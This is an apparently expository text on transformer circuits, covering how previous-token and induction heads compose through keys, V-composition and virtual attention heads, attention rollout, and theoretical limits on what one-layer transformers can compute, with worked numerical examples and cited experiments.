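A one-layer model can't form an induction head because its key at B contains nothing about the A before it. The Anthropic researchers tested this explanation by putting that information into the key directly. In their "smeared key" models, each head has one extra trainable number, $\alpha$, and replaces every key with a blend of that position's key and the previous one:

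$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns $\alpha$ into a number between 0 and 1, and the first position keeps its own key.

A single head processes the sequence "start, A, B, C, A" and gives a score of 4 when the query and the key come from the same token. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 1, it is a standard head and attends to the two A's.

| $\sigma(\alpha)$ | Score of B | Score of each A | Attention on B |
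|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 88% |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 93% |

At 0, the single head gives B the same attention as the composed pair did in the earlier example, and training can reach this value by lowering one number.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that with this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than standard two-layer models.

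The experiment isolates K-composition because it changes only the keys. The query still contains only the current token, the value still contains only the attended token, and the one-layer model still has no second layer. The change adds the previous token's contribution to the key, which a previous-token head normally supplies through K-composition. If one-layer models had failed because they lacked depth in general, or richer queries or values, blending the keys should not have helped. The earlier start in two-layer models is also consistent with this explanation, since those models no longer have to form a previous-token head first.

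The experiment shows only that shifted keys are enough to produce induction heads. A standard model might form them another way, and some of GPT-2's induction heads seem to use pointers. Finding out what a trained induction head depends on requires ablation.

### Removing the previous-token heads

The same 2022 paper draws on more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, but they can't show whether induction heads depend on K-composition. Each time the researchers removed a head, they kept the attention patterns of all later heads as they were in the intact model. K-composition works by changing those patterns, so this method hides its effect. The ablations are still good evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models.

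In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer, on a matching task. Each sequence contains an image and its label, a second image and its label, and then one of the two images again. The model must give that image's label. Labels change at random between sequences, so memorising them doesn't help. The trained model was right 99.99% of the time, whereas guessing between the two labels would be right 50% of the time.

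Three of the first-layer heads attended to the previous token. The researchers removed these three heads, and separately the other five. They ran each removal once with the second layer's attention patterns held fixed, so that only the information it moved could change, and once with its values held fixed, so that only where it attended could change.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns held fixed | Accuracy with values held fixed |
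|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads matter almost entirely through where the second layer attends, as the two-head account predicts. (The other five matter through the values, which is V-composition. Elhage and colleagues had found no significant V-composition in their model.)

Holding the values fixed leaves open whether the previous-token head acts through the later head's keys or its queries, because both affect the attention pattern. The structure of the task is the main evidence that it acts through the keys. The final image always comes after the second label, which is unrelated to which earlier image the final one matches, so a previous-token head can add nothing useful to the query. But at each label position it can add the image that the label belongs to, which the later head needs in its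 keys.

Removing one head at a time can hide the contributions of other heads. When Singh and colleagues removed each previous-token head on its own, only one removal had a strong effect. They then left only one head active in each layer and held the second layer's values fixed. Each of the three previous-token heads brought at least one induction head above 50%, and the best pair reached 90%. One previous-token head fed three induction heads, another fed two and the third fed one.

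The induction heads were just as redundant. The strongest one could reach 98% without the others in its layer, but removing it lowered the full model's score by only about one percentage point. A researcher who ran only that ablation might have concluded that the head was unimportant.

### How the pair forms

Singh and colleagues also studied how the circuit forms during training, using a model with a single active head in its second layer. They used a method called clamping, which sets chosen activations to ideal values at every training step while the rest of the model learns as usual. If the loss still stays flat and then drops suddenly, the parts left to learn must still depend on one another.

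| Supplied throughout training | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The previous-token head's whole job | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying of the label | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head's job and copying | Close to a smooth decline |
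| Everything except copying | Smooth decline |

The researchers conclude that three parts interact: marking by the previous-token head, and matching and copying by the induction head. Earlier work had mostly discussed the first two. The model learned each part fairly smoothly once it had the other two, so the abrupt change in training does not come from any one part being slow to learn.

A toy calculation explains the plateau. Suppose the model's success depends on the product of three numbers, one for each part, and all three start at 0.1. The training signal for each part is proportional to the product of the other two numbers, which is 0.01. Supplying one part in full sets its number to 1 and raises the signal for the remaining two to 0.1. Supplying two parts raises the signal for the third to 1. Writing the marks in the first layer and reading them in the induction head each help little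 until the model has learned the other.

Induction heads formed later when the model was given either more kinds of image or more labels. More kinds of image slowed the matching step but not the copying step, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. The delay alone therefore does not show whether K-composition or the copying that follows it was slowed.

A further experiment concerns where in the residual stream the marks are. The researchers took the first layer of a fully trained model, froze it, and trained a new second layer on top. Every frozen layer did its job well, but the new second layer learned much faster when its initial weights came from the same random start as the frozen layer. Different starts apparently lead first layers to write their marks along different directions, and a second layer learns sooner if it already reads from roughly the right ones. K-composition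 would lead one to expect this, since it depends on the product of the two heads' matrices and not on either matrix alone. (The second layer also has to read its values from the right directions, so keys may not explain the whole difference.)

### What two heads leave unexplained

Removing previous-token heads shows that induction heads need them, but not that the simple account explains everything an induction head does. In a comment on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Scherlis estimates how much it does explain in Redwood's two-layer models. Redwood replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the head's contribution remained. For example, if the loss is 3.00 in the intact model, 3.40 without the head and 3.14 with the idealised version, the idealised version recovers 65% of the difference.

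For the previous-token head, a pattern that attends only to the previous token recovered 99% of the head's contribution. For the induction head, Redwood used a pattern that attends to exact matches, or to the first token if there are none, and this recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%. The rest was unexplained, although K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK matrix. The simple account seems right about the main link but incomplete about what the induction head matches.

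Redwood's researchers also developed a stricter test. Idealised attention scores test whether a head attends where the account predicts, whatever the reason. *Causal scrubbing* describes a method that tests the reason too. A researcher identifies the parts of the computation that are irrelevant under an account and replaces their activations with activations from a different text. If the account is complete, the model should predict as well as before. On the simple account, for instance, an induction head's key at B needs only the identity of the token before B, so everything else in that key could come from an unrelated text.

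*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies causal scrubbing to a two-layer attention-only model and measures the percentage of the loss recovered. The simple two-head account did not recover all of the heads' effect, so the researchers had to extend the account.

Other results suggest that the original account of induction heads is incomplete, but they don't overturn it. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, found that some induction heads also use the tokens before the current one, which helps them choose between several earlier continuations. This agrees with Redwood's two-token matches and with the corrected scores for the 2021 model, where two induction heads read from a second first-layer head. Matching a longer stretch of text takes more composition, including some Q-composition.

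Trained induction heads do more than handle exact repeats of a token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore simplifies when it calls the two kinds of head together sufficient for induction in the small two-layer model, though the description is fair for exact repeats.

### Larger models

In 2022, researchers had much less evidence for models with MLP blocks. The Anthropic team could not reverse-engineer induction heads in such models, so it defined the heads by their behaviour. Tom Lieberum used the same definition to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward. A head can meet that definition without relying on K-composition, as GPT-2's pointers show.

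In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models copy repeated sequences. Pythia is a family of open language models, and they studied five sizes, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their results are a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any particular list of linked heads.

The researchers used ACDC, an automated method that removes connections between a model's components and keeps those that matter most to the model's output. The model had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D ... A B C. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. Three runs per condition in each of the five models produced 75 circuits.

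The circuits contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. These differences don't show that models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms, because connections that ACDC had selected for one band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits that did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues confirmed that the tests could detect a real difference by using small transformers that they had trained to follow two separate rules.

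Researchers often check a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of any component that sends at least one selected connection. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so much of the accuracy of a circuit that passes this check may come from connections outside it.

If ACDC's circuit lacks a K-composition link between a previous-token head and an induction head, that is weak evidence that the link does nothing. ACDC may have dropped the link because another previous-token head supplies the same information, as the redundant heads did in Singh and colleagues' model.

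## V-composition: changing what a later head moves

In V-composition, part of what a later head moves is information that an earlier head brought to the position the later head reads from. The information travels in two steps, for example from position 2 to position 5 through the earlier head, and then from position 5 to position 9 through the later one. Elhage and colleagues call the combined operation a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern and its own OV matrix.

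### Multiplying out two heads

Let $A^1$ and $A^2$ be the attention patterns of the earlier and the later head on some text, and let $x_k$ be the residual stream at position $k$ before either head writes. If we leave out the rest of the model, the stream at position $j$ after the earlier head has written is

$$x_j + \sum_k A^1_{jk}\, W_{OV}^1\, x_k.$$

The later head averages these vectors with its own weights and applies its own OV matrix. At position $i$ it therefore writes

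$$\underbrace{\sum_j A^2_{ij}\, W_{OV}^2\, x_j}_{\text{later head alone}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \Big(\sum_j A^2_{ij} A^1_{jk}\Big)\, W_{OV}^2 W_{OV}^1\, x_k}_{\text{virtual head}}.$$

The expression in brackets is the $(i,k)$ entry of the matrix product $A^2A^1$, so the virtual head has the attention pattern $A^2A^1$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV}^2W_{OV}^1$.

Each row of the combined pattern still sums to one:

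$$\sum_k \sum_j A^2_{ij} A^1_{jk} = \sum_j A^2_{ij} \Big(\sum_k A^1_{jk}\Big) = \sum_j A^2_{ij} = 1.$$

No entry is negative either, so each row is a proper set of attention weights. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) use the same fact for chains of any length in *Attention is not all you need*.

The combined OV matrix can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, so in GPT-2 small its rank is at most 64. It may be much lower, because the later head picks up only the part of the earlier head's output that lies in directions its $W_V$ reads. If there is no such part, the product is zero and the virtual head moves nothing, even though it still has an attention pattern.

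Neither head can attend forwards, so the virtual head can't either, and the intermediate position can't come before the source or after the destination. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) points out that a virtual head therefore can't do the job of an induction head. In the sequence start, A, B, C, A, it would have to attend from the final A to B by way of the first A, at position 2. But B is at position 3, and a head at position 2 can't attend to it.

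### Two steps back

If two heads in successive layers each put 0.9 of their attention on the previous token and 0.1 on the current one, four routes lead from the destination back to a source.

| Later head | Earlier head | Weight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| one back | one back | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | two back |
| one back | stays | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | one back |
| stays | one back | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | one back |
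| stays | stays | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | current token |

The virtual head therefore puts 0.81 on the token two back, 0.18 on the token one back and 0.01 on the current token.

In a small example, the stream holds three numbers at each position. The earlier head copies the first number into the second, and the later head doubles the second number and writes the result into the third. At the start, only the first number is filled, with 10 at position 4, 20 at position 5 and 30 at position 6.

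The earlier head writes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 at position 5 and 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21 at position 6. The later head then writes 2 × (0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 21) = 24 at position 6. The virtual head gives the same answer in one step: 2 × (0.81 × 10 + 0.18 × 20 + 0.01 × 30) = 24. The later head reads only the second number, so in this example it would write nothing without the earlier head.

Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back. They suggest, without testing it, that virtual heads may already supply any useful information about that token.

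### The subject of the previous clause

The steps can also depend on content. Elhage and colleagues give the example of attending to the subject of the previous clause, which a model could build from simpler patterns. In "The dogs barked because the cat hissed", an earlier head could attend from each word to the subject of its clause, and a later head could attend from each word to the previous clause.

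Suppose the later head puts an attention weight of 0.8 on "barked" and 0.2 on "because" from "hissed". From "barked", the earlier head puts 0.9 on "dogs" and 0.1 on "barked". From "because", it puts 0.5 on "dogs" and 0.5 on "because". The virtual head then puts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 on "dogs", 0.08 on "barked" and 0.10 on "because". If the earlier head's OV matrix copies whether a noun is plural, and the later head's values include that information, then the residual stream at "hissed" will contain the fact that the previous clause had a plural subject.

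The order of the layers matters here. If the subject head were in the later layer, it would attend from "hissed" to "cat", where the previous-clause head would already have brought something from "barked" or "because". The virtual head would then move information about the verb or the conjunction instead of the subject. With two previous-token heads, the order doesn't change the combined pattern, because each head attends one token back.

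### Why the other kinds do not reduce to another head

Once the attention patterns are fixed, V-composition is linear. If the earlier head wrote vectors twice as long, the virtual head's output would double. K-composition and Q-composition are not linear, because the earlier head's contribution goes through the later head's softmax. In the induction example, which uses K-composition, the previous-token head gave B a score of 4 and so raised B's attention weight from 0.2 to 0.932. Doubling what the previous-token head writes would double the score to 8 but raise the weight only to 0.999. Because the earlier head's pattern is inside an exponential, one can't multiply it out to get a pattern and an OV matrix for the pair.

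With fixed attention patterns, V-composition is linear, so each source position adds its own vector to a virtual head's output, regardless of what the other positions hold. V-composition alone therefore can't make the output depend on whether two tokens match, as an induction head's output does. It can only pass on the results of comparisons that the composed heads make in their attention patterns.

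A virtual head also has no QK matrix of its own. An ordinary head can learn any attention pattern its QK matrix allows, but a virtual head's pattern can change only if one of its two component heads changes, and those heads usually serve other functions too.

A single ordinary head in the first layer can't always replace the virtual head. It could attend two tokens back, since that depends only on position. But in the example with the dogs, the weight on "dogs" depends on what the heads do at a third word, "barked". Replacing "barked" with a word the later head ignores would also change the balance between "dogs" and "because", even though those two words stay the same. An ordinary first-layer head can't do this, for the same reason that it can't do induction on its own. The virtual head is therefore "another head" in form, with one pattern and one OV matrix, but some of these patterns still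 need two layers.

### Counting virtual heads

To count the virtual heads in a model, choose which layers the chain passes through and then one head in each. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, Dong and colleagues give the number of chains of $l$ heads as

$$\binom{L}{l} H^l.$$

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads.

| Heads in the chain | Choices of layers | Choices of heads | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
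| 1 | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| 2 | 66 | 144 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 220 | 1,728 | 380,160 |
| 4 | 495 | 20,736 | 10,264,320 |

If we count chains of every length, including the direct path that skips all the heads, there are $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of ordinary heads grows linearly with the number of layers, while the number of pairs of heads grows quadratically and the number of triples cubically. They also consider an ordinary head too large for some jobs. It takes up a whole attention pattern and, in GPT-2 small, 64 dimensions, but a model needs to move very little information to track whether a text is in the first or third person, or in the past or present tense. Virtual heads might do these jobs without taking up an ordinary head.

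V-composition adds less capacity than these counts suggest. GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights per head, not counting biases, and 9,504 separate heads would need 66 times as many attention weights as the model has. The virtual heads have no weights of their own. Their patterns and OV matrices are all products of the same 144 patterns and 144 OV matrices, so training can't adjust one virtual head without affecting many others.

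### Removing paths by length

In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues saw no significant V-composition between any two heads. Many small contributions could still add up, so they also measured how much all the virtual heads together contribute to the model's predictions.

A virtual head can't simply be set to zero, because it isn't a separate component with its own output. It appears only when the model's equations are expanded, and running the model in that form would be extremely slow. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" instead runs the model several times with frozen attention patterns, so that removing a head's output affects later heads only through their values.

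The method takes one run for each path length, after the initial one.

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path from embedding to logits remains.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. Those outputs came from heads that read only the embedding, so the model now includes the direct path and all paths through one head.
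4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved in the previous run. Each repeat allows paths through one more head.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the contribution of the paths that the new run has added.

A toy model with one position and one number in its stream shows why this works. The number starts at 1. The earlier head's OV matrix is 0.5 and the later head's is 0.4. Every attention weight is 1 because there is only one position.

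| Run | Earlier head computes | Earlier head adds | Later head computes | Later head adds | Final stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| No heads | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Up to one head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Up to two heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The last two runs differ by 0.2, which is the virtual head's contribution, 0.4 × 0.5. In a two-layer model the last run always matches the normal run, so three runs are enough. A 12-layer attention-only model would take 13 runs, even with 23 trillion paths.

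*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also froze the attention patterns in its ablations, but removed only one head in each. In the toy model, removing the earlier head this way lowers the final number from 2.1 to 1.4. This drop of 0.7 is the sum of the 0.5 that the head contributes directly and the 0.2 that it contributes through the virtual head, and this kind of ablation can't separate them.

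In the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads had only a small marginal effect on the loss. They concluded that anyone trying to understand this model should focus on the direct path and on individual heads, mainly those in the second layer. The software bug that distorted their composition scores affected only one diagram, so it does not undermine this result.

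The result applies only to V-composition. The frozen attention patterns still include the first layer's contributions through keys and queries, so an induction head's output counts as a path through one head even though that head needed an earlier one to find its target. The method also measures only the net effect of the virtual heads, which could be small even if their individual effects were large, because some might help the model's predictions while others harm them.

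Dong and colleagues had already tested paths of different lengths in small trained models, on three tasks: memorising random labels, sorting letters and finding the outer boundary of a set of points. They made predictions using only the sum of a random sample of paths of one length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing.

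They expected this, because each extra head in a path averages vectors that are already averages. They prove that in a network with only attention layers, the vectors at different positions quickly become identical as the network gets deeper, as long as the weights are not too large. A residual stream prevents this by letting information skip layers. The experiment tests long paths more harshly than the one by Elhage and colleagues, because it uses them without the short ones, so a long path that only corrects the output of shorter ones would look useless.

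### Is V-composition more important in larger models?

Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads may be much more important in larger and more complex models, because there are many of them and they might do small jobs.

More recent work shows that V-composition can be essential even in a tiny model. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* describes a model with two layers and one head in each. The input contains two names, one of them twice, and the correct output is the name that occurs once. The paper measures each kind of composition by subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values, one at a time.

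| First layer's output removed from | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% |
| Values | about 93% |
| Keys | about 27% |

According to the paper's abstract, the composition is mainly through queries and keys, but in these figures the values rank well above the keys. The matching model of Singh and colleagues, which also had two layers, relied on V-composition from several first-layer heads too.

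Guessing between the two names would give 50% accuracy, but the ablated model gets only about 7%, so the ablation makes the model output the wrong name rather than just removing information. The 93% is therefore not the share of the task that V-composition performs. The task doesn't require V-composition either, since the same paper reports that a one-layer model with two heads, which has no composition, solves it perfectly. The two-layer model may rely on V-composition because it had only one head per layer. It is also smaller than the model in which virtual heads mattered little, so it isn't evidence that they matter more as models grow.

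The evidence from larger models is indirect and mixed. GPT-2 small has at least some useful V-composition. For instance, *Talking Heads* reports value composition from a duplicate-token head, L3H0, to an inhibition head, L7H9, in the circuit that avoids repeating a name. However, Wang found in 2026 that most V-composition scores are below chance in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. A few strong links could still matter among thousands of weak ones, so these scores don't refute the conjecture, but they are not evidence that V-composition becomes the norm in larger models.

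A researcher can also remove a head under two conditions, once with later attention patterns frozen and once with them free to change. If the damage is the same either way, the head's influence on those patterns probably matters little for whatever the researcher is measuring. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from the two kinds of ablation. This doesn't show that the heads in that study work through V-composition, because a head that acts directly on the logits would give the same result.

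Repeating the path-length experiment on a large model would be a more direct test, but MLP blocks make it harder to run and interpret. They are nonlinear, so even with frozen attention patterns the model's output is no longer a sum of separate paths. An experimenter would have to decide whether to freeze the MLP blocks too, and whether to count a path through an MLP block as a virtual head.

### Attention rollout

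Researchers multiplied attention patterns across layers before the term "virtual attention head" existed. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, which estimates how much each input token contributes to each position in a higher layer. Rollout averages the patterns of all the heads in a layer and mixes the result in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the information already in the stream at each position. It then multiplies the mixed patterns of successive layers.

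For two layers with one head each, rollout gives

$$(0.5A^2 + 0.5I)(0.5A^1 + 0.5I) = 0.25\,(I + A^1 + A^2 + A^2A^1).$$

These are the same four paths as before: the direct path, each head by itself and the virtual head. Rollout gives each a quarter of the weight. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) also describes rollout as a sum over paths. For the two previous-token heads above, rollout puts 0.2025 on the token two back, 0.495 on the token one back and 0.3025 on the current token.

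Rollout leaves out the OV matrices, so it doesn't show whether the later head reads what the earlier one wrote, how large the resulting vector is, or whether that vector raises or lowers the logit of the correct token. If $W_{OV}^2W_{OV}^1$ is zero, the virtual head moves nothing, but rollout still gives it a quarter of the weight. Rollout also leaves out what MLP blocks do to the residual stream, and averaging the heads in a layer hides which ones work together.

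The K-composition version of the toy induction head shows how this can mislead. From the final A, the induction head puts 0.932 of its attention on B, and from B the previous-token head attends to the first A. The combined pattern therefore puts 0.932 on the first A. But the induction head copies only the token block, while the previous-token head writes into the predecessor block, so the product of their OV matrices is zero and no information moves from the first A to the final one along this path. The first A does matter, because it affects the induction head's key at B, but rollout doesn't account for that effect.

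Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that had to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural after words such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout and 0.29 with the raw attention weights. When they used gradients to measure importance instead, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.46. For a pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, the correlations with gradients were only 0.13 and 0.09.

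Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout depends on many simplifying assumptions. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises their evaluation for comparing rollout with little besides raw attention, and for not using benchmarks where each token's importance is known independently of the network. Its own method adds gradients and relevance scores for each head, so the results depend on which answer is being explained.

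Rollout also needs an adjustment for models like GPT-2, whose heads cannot attend to later tokens. If two heads in successive layers spread their attention evenly over all permitted positions in a three-token text, their combined pattern at the last position puts 61% on the first token, 28% on the second and 11% on the third. More layers shift more weight towards the start, whatever the text contains. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without this restriction, and they recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before using rollout on models that have it.

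## Why multi-step algorithms need heads in more than one layer

In a lookup, a head finds a position by its content and copies information from it. Composition lets one lookup depend on the result of another. In induction, a later head can find B only because an earlier head has already looked up what came before B. A single layer runs all its lookups at the same time, so none of them can use another's result. One layer can still perform multi-step tasks, but doing so can require far more resources.

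### What one layer has to work with

In an attention-only model with one layer, the logits at the destination are

$$W_U\,x_{\text{dst}} + \sum_h \sum_{\text{src}} A^h_{\text{dst},\text{src}}\; W_U W_{OV}^h\, x_{\text{src}}.$$

The first term depends only on the current token. Each of the other terms corresponds to one attended token and adjusts the logits by an amount that depends on that token, the current token and their positions. The rest of the text affects this amount only through the softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one.

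Elhage and colleagues call such patterns skip-trigrams. Each consists of an attended token, a current token and a predicted token. They found that even these patterns have side effects. If a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", making "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the head's output depends only on "keep", and the current token can only scale that output up or down.

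### The cost of induction in one layer

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that the size a single layer needs to perform induction grows with the length of the text. At every position, the model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it, or a special symbol if there is no earlier occurrence. If the layer has $h$ heads and its vectors have $m$ numbers of $p$ bits each, then $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the number of tokens $n$, even if the vocabulary has only three symbols.

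The proof turns the layer into a way for two people to communicate.

1. Alice has a string of $k$ bits. Bob has a number between 1 and $k$ and wants to know the bit at that place. Only Alice may send a message. She needs at least $k$ bits, because with fewer, two different strings would produce the same message and Bob could not tell them apart.
2. Together they write a text for the transformer. Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob puts a 0 before each bit, except that he puts "?" before the one he wants. The text ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, the text is 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?. The correct output at the end is 1, which is Alice's third bit.
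3. They work out each head's output at the final position. Alice knows that the last token is "?", so she can compute the query. She can also compute the keys and values at her own positions, because each depends only on one token and its position.
4. For each head, Alice sends the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of her total attention weight before normalisation. Suppose that in one coordinate her weights add up to 6 and her average is 0.5, while Bob's weights add up to 2 and his average is 1. The head's output is (6 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/8, or 0.625, and Bob needed only two numbers from Alice to find it.
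5. Alice's whole message takes about $hmp$ bits, times a constant. Bob can now compute the model's output, which is the bit he wanted. The message must therefore have at least $k$ bits, and $k$ is $(n-1)/2$.

The proof allows any function of a single position before and after the attention step, so adding an MLP block doesn't help.

With two layers, one head in each is enough: a previous-token head followed by an induction head, connected by K-composition. The vectors can have a fixed size, and the precision needs to grow only with $\log n$, provided the vocabulary is no larger than $n$. Doubling the length of the text doubles the minimum size the bound sets for a one-layer model, but adds only a fixed number of bits to each number in the two-layer model.

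Similar arguments apply to other tasks. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) gives nearly the same bound for deciding whether a graph is connected, finding a shortest path and detecting a cycle. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) cites another bound for checking whether brackets are balanced.

### Where the bound does not apply

The bound is weak for short texts. In a layer the size of one in GPT-2 small, Alice would send 65 numbers for each of 12 heads, or 780 in total. The longest text of this form that GPT-2 accepts has 1,023 tokens and contains 511 of her bits. Even at one bit per number, her message would be long enough to carry them all, so the proof rules out nothing at this length. At 16 bits per number, the proof could apply only to texts of about 25,000 tokens or more.

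The bound also applies only to models that are right for every possible text, so a single layer that handles most ordinary repeats but fails on some unusual ones doesn't contradict it.

Step 3 of the argument fails for architectures that mix neighbouring tokens before attention. In Anthropic's smeared-key models, for example, the keys at Alice's positions depend on Bob's tokens, so she can't compute them alone. The theorem is therefore consistent with the improvement in one-layer models with such keys.

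### Looking up the result of a lookup

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove a related limit for function composition. A prompt states who each person's mother is, then what each mother's profession is, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. The answer must appear at the token "John". If each function has $n$ possible inputs and outputs, a layer with $H$ heads of size $d$ and $p$ bits per number can't always answer correctly when

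$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n.$$

In the proof, Xavier has the question, Grace has the list of mothers and Faye has the list of professions. Grace can send Xavier any amount of information, so he can learn that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the question is about Helen. There are $n^n$ possible lists of professions, so she needs $n\log_2 n$ bits to describe hers in full. But Xavier needs only $d+1$ numbers per head from her to compute the attention output. If those numbers hold fewer than $n\log_2 n$ bits, two different lists must give him the same numbers.

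For a layer like those in GPT-2 small, at 16 bits per number, the left side is 12,480 bits. The limit therefore applies only from about 1,220 people upward, and a prompt with that many facts would not fit into GPT-2's context. For 2,000 people, the theorem implies that the layer is wrong at least 14% of the time when the lists and the question are random. This lower bound on the error rate never exceeds a third, however long the lists are.

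Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the first function plays almost no part in the proof, since the proof puts no limit on Grace's help. The same reasoning applies to a prompt that lists birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. This is difficult because the search term, "Einstein", is not at the last token, where the search has to happen.

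A second layer can remove this difficulty through Q-composition. If each fact took up a single position, a first-layer head could bring "Helen" to the question, and a second-layer head could use "Helen" in its query to find her profession. (In ordinary text, a fact spans several tokens, so the model would also need heads that gather each fact in one place.)

The paper looks for the root causes of hallucinations in large language models, but this theorem covers only one-layer models. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper models have the same weakness, and give a few anecdotal examples. They also have a result for any fixed number of layers, but it concerns harder tasks, such as deciding whether a chain of steps connects two items, and it depends on an unproven conjecture about computer memory.

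### Four hops in four layers

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) use a task called $k$-hop to study how much depth a longer chain of lookups needs. One hop is the induction task above. Each later hop repeats the task from the position the previous hop reached, looking only at earlier positions. After $k$ hops, the model must output the token it has reached.

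In the sequence D, E, C, D, B, C, A, B, A, the hops start from the final A at position 9. The last A before it is at position 7, so the first hop goes to the next letter, B at position 8. The earlier B is at position 5, so the second hop goes to C at position 6. The third hop goes to D at position 4, and the fourth goes to the answer, E at position 2.

A model that followed one hop per layer after the first would need $k+1$ layers to follow $k$ hops. Sanford and colleagues construct a transformer that needs only $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers, with one head per layer and vectors of a fixed size. In their method, called pointer doubling, each position stores the number of another position, and each further layer doubles how many hops that pointer covers.

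| Position | Token | Layer 1: token before | Layer 2: one hop | Layer 3: two hops | Layer 4: four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | E | D | none | none | none |
| 4 | D | C | 2 | none | none |
| 6 | C | B | 4 | 2 | none |
| 8 | B | A | 6 | 4 | none |
| 9 | A | B | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Sanford and colleagues don't use the names of the three kinds of composition, but they describe the construction well.

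1. The head in layer 1 is a previous-token head. It reads only the embedding, so there is no composition yet.
2. The head in layer 2 is an induction head, which depends on the first head through K-composition. It copies the number of the position it attends to as well as the token, so position 9 now stores "8" and B.
3. The head in layer 3 uses the stored pointer as its query. From position 9, it attends to position 8, which is Q-composition. It then copies the pointer stored there, "6", which is V-composition. Both links are to the head in layer 2.
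4. The head in layer 4 does the same with the two-hop pointers. From position 9, it attends to position 6 and copies the "2" stored there, along with the token E. Its Q- and V-composition are both with the head in layer 3.

Q-composition alone would only let the head attend to the position its pointer leads to. V-composition lets it copy another pointer of the same length from there, which doubles the number of hops covered. For 16 hops, the method needs six layers instead of 17, and for 1,000 hops it needs 11 instead of 1,001. When the number of hops $k$ isn't a power of two, the model keeps a second pointer and adds the pieces, for example four hops and one hop to make five.

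The method requires every position to compute its own pointers in parallel. In layer 3, position 6 computes where two hops lead, while position 9 computes the pointer to position 6 that it will use later. Most of this work goes unused for any one answer.

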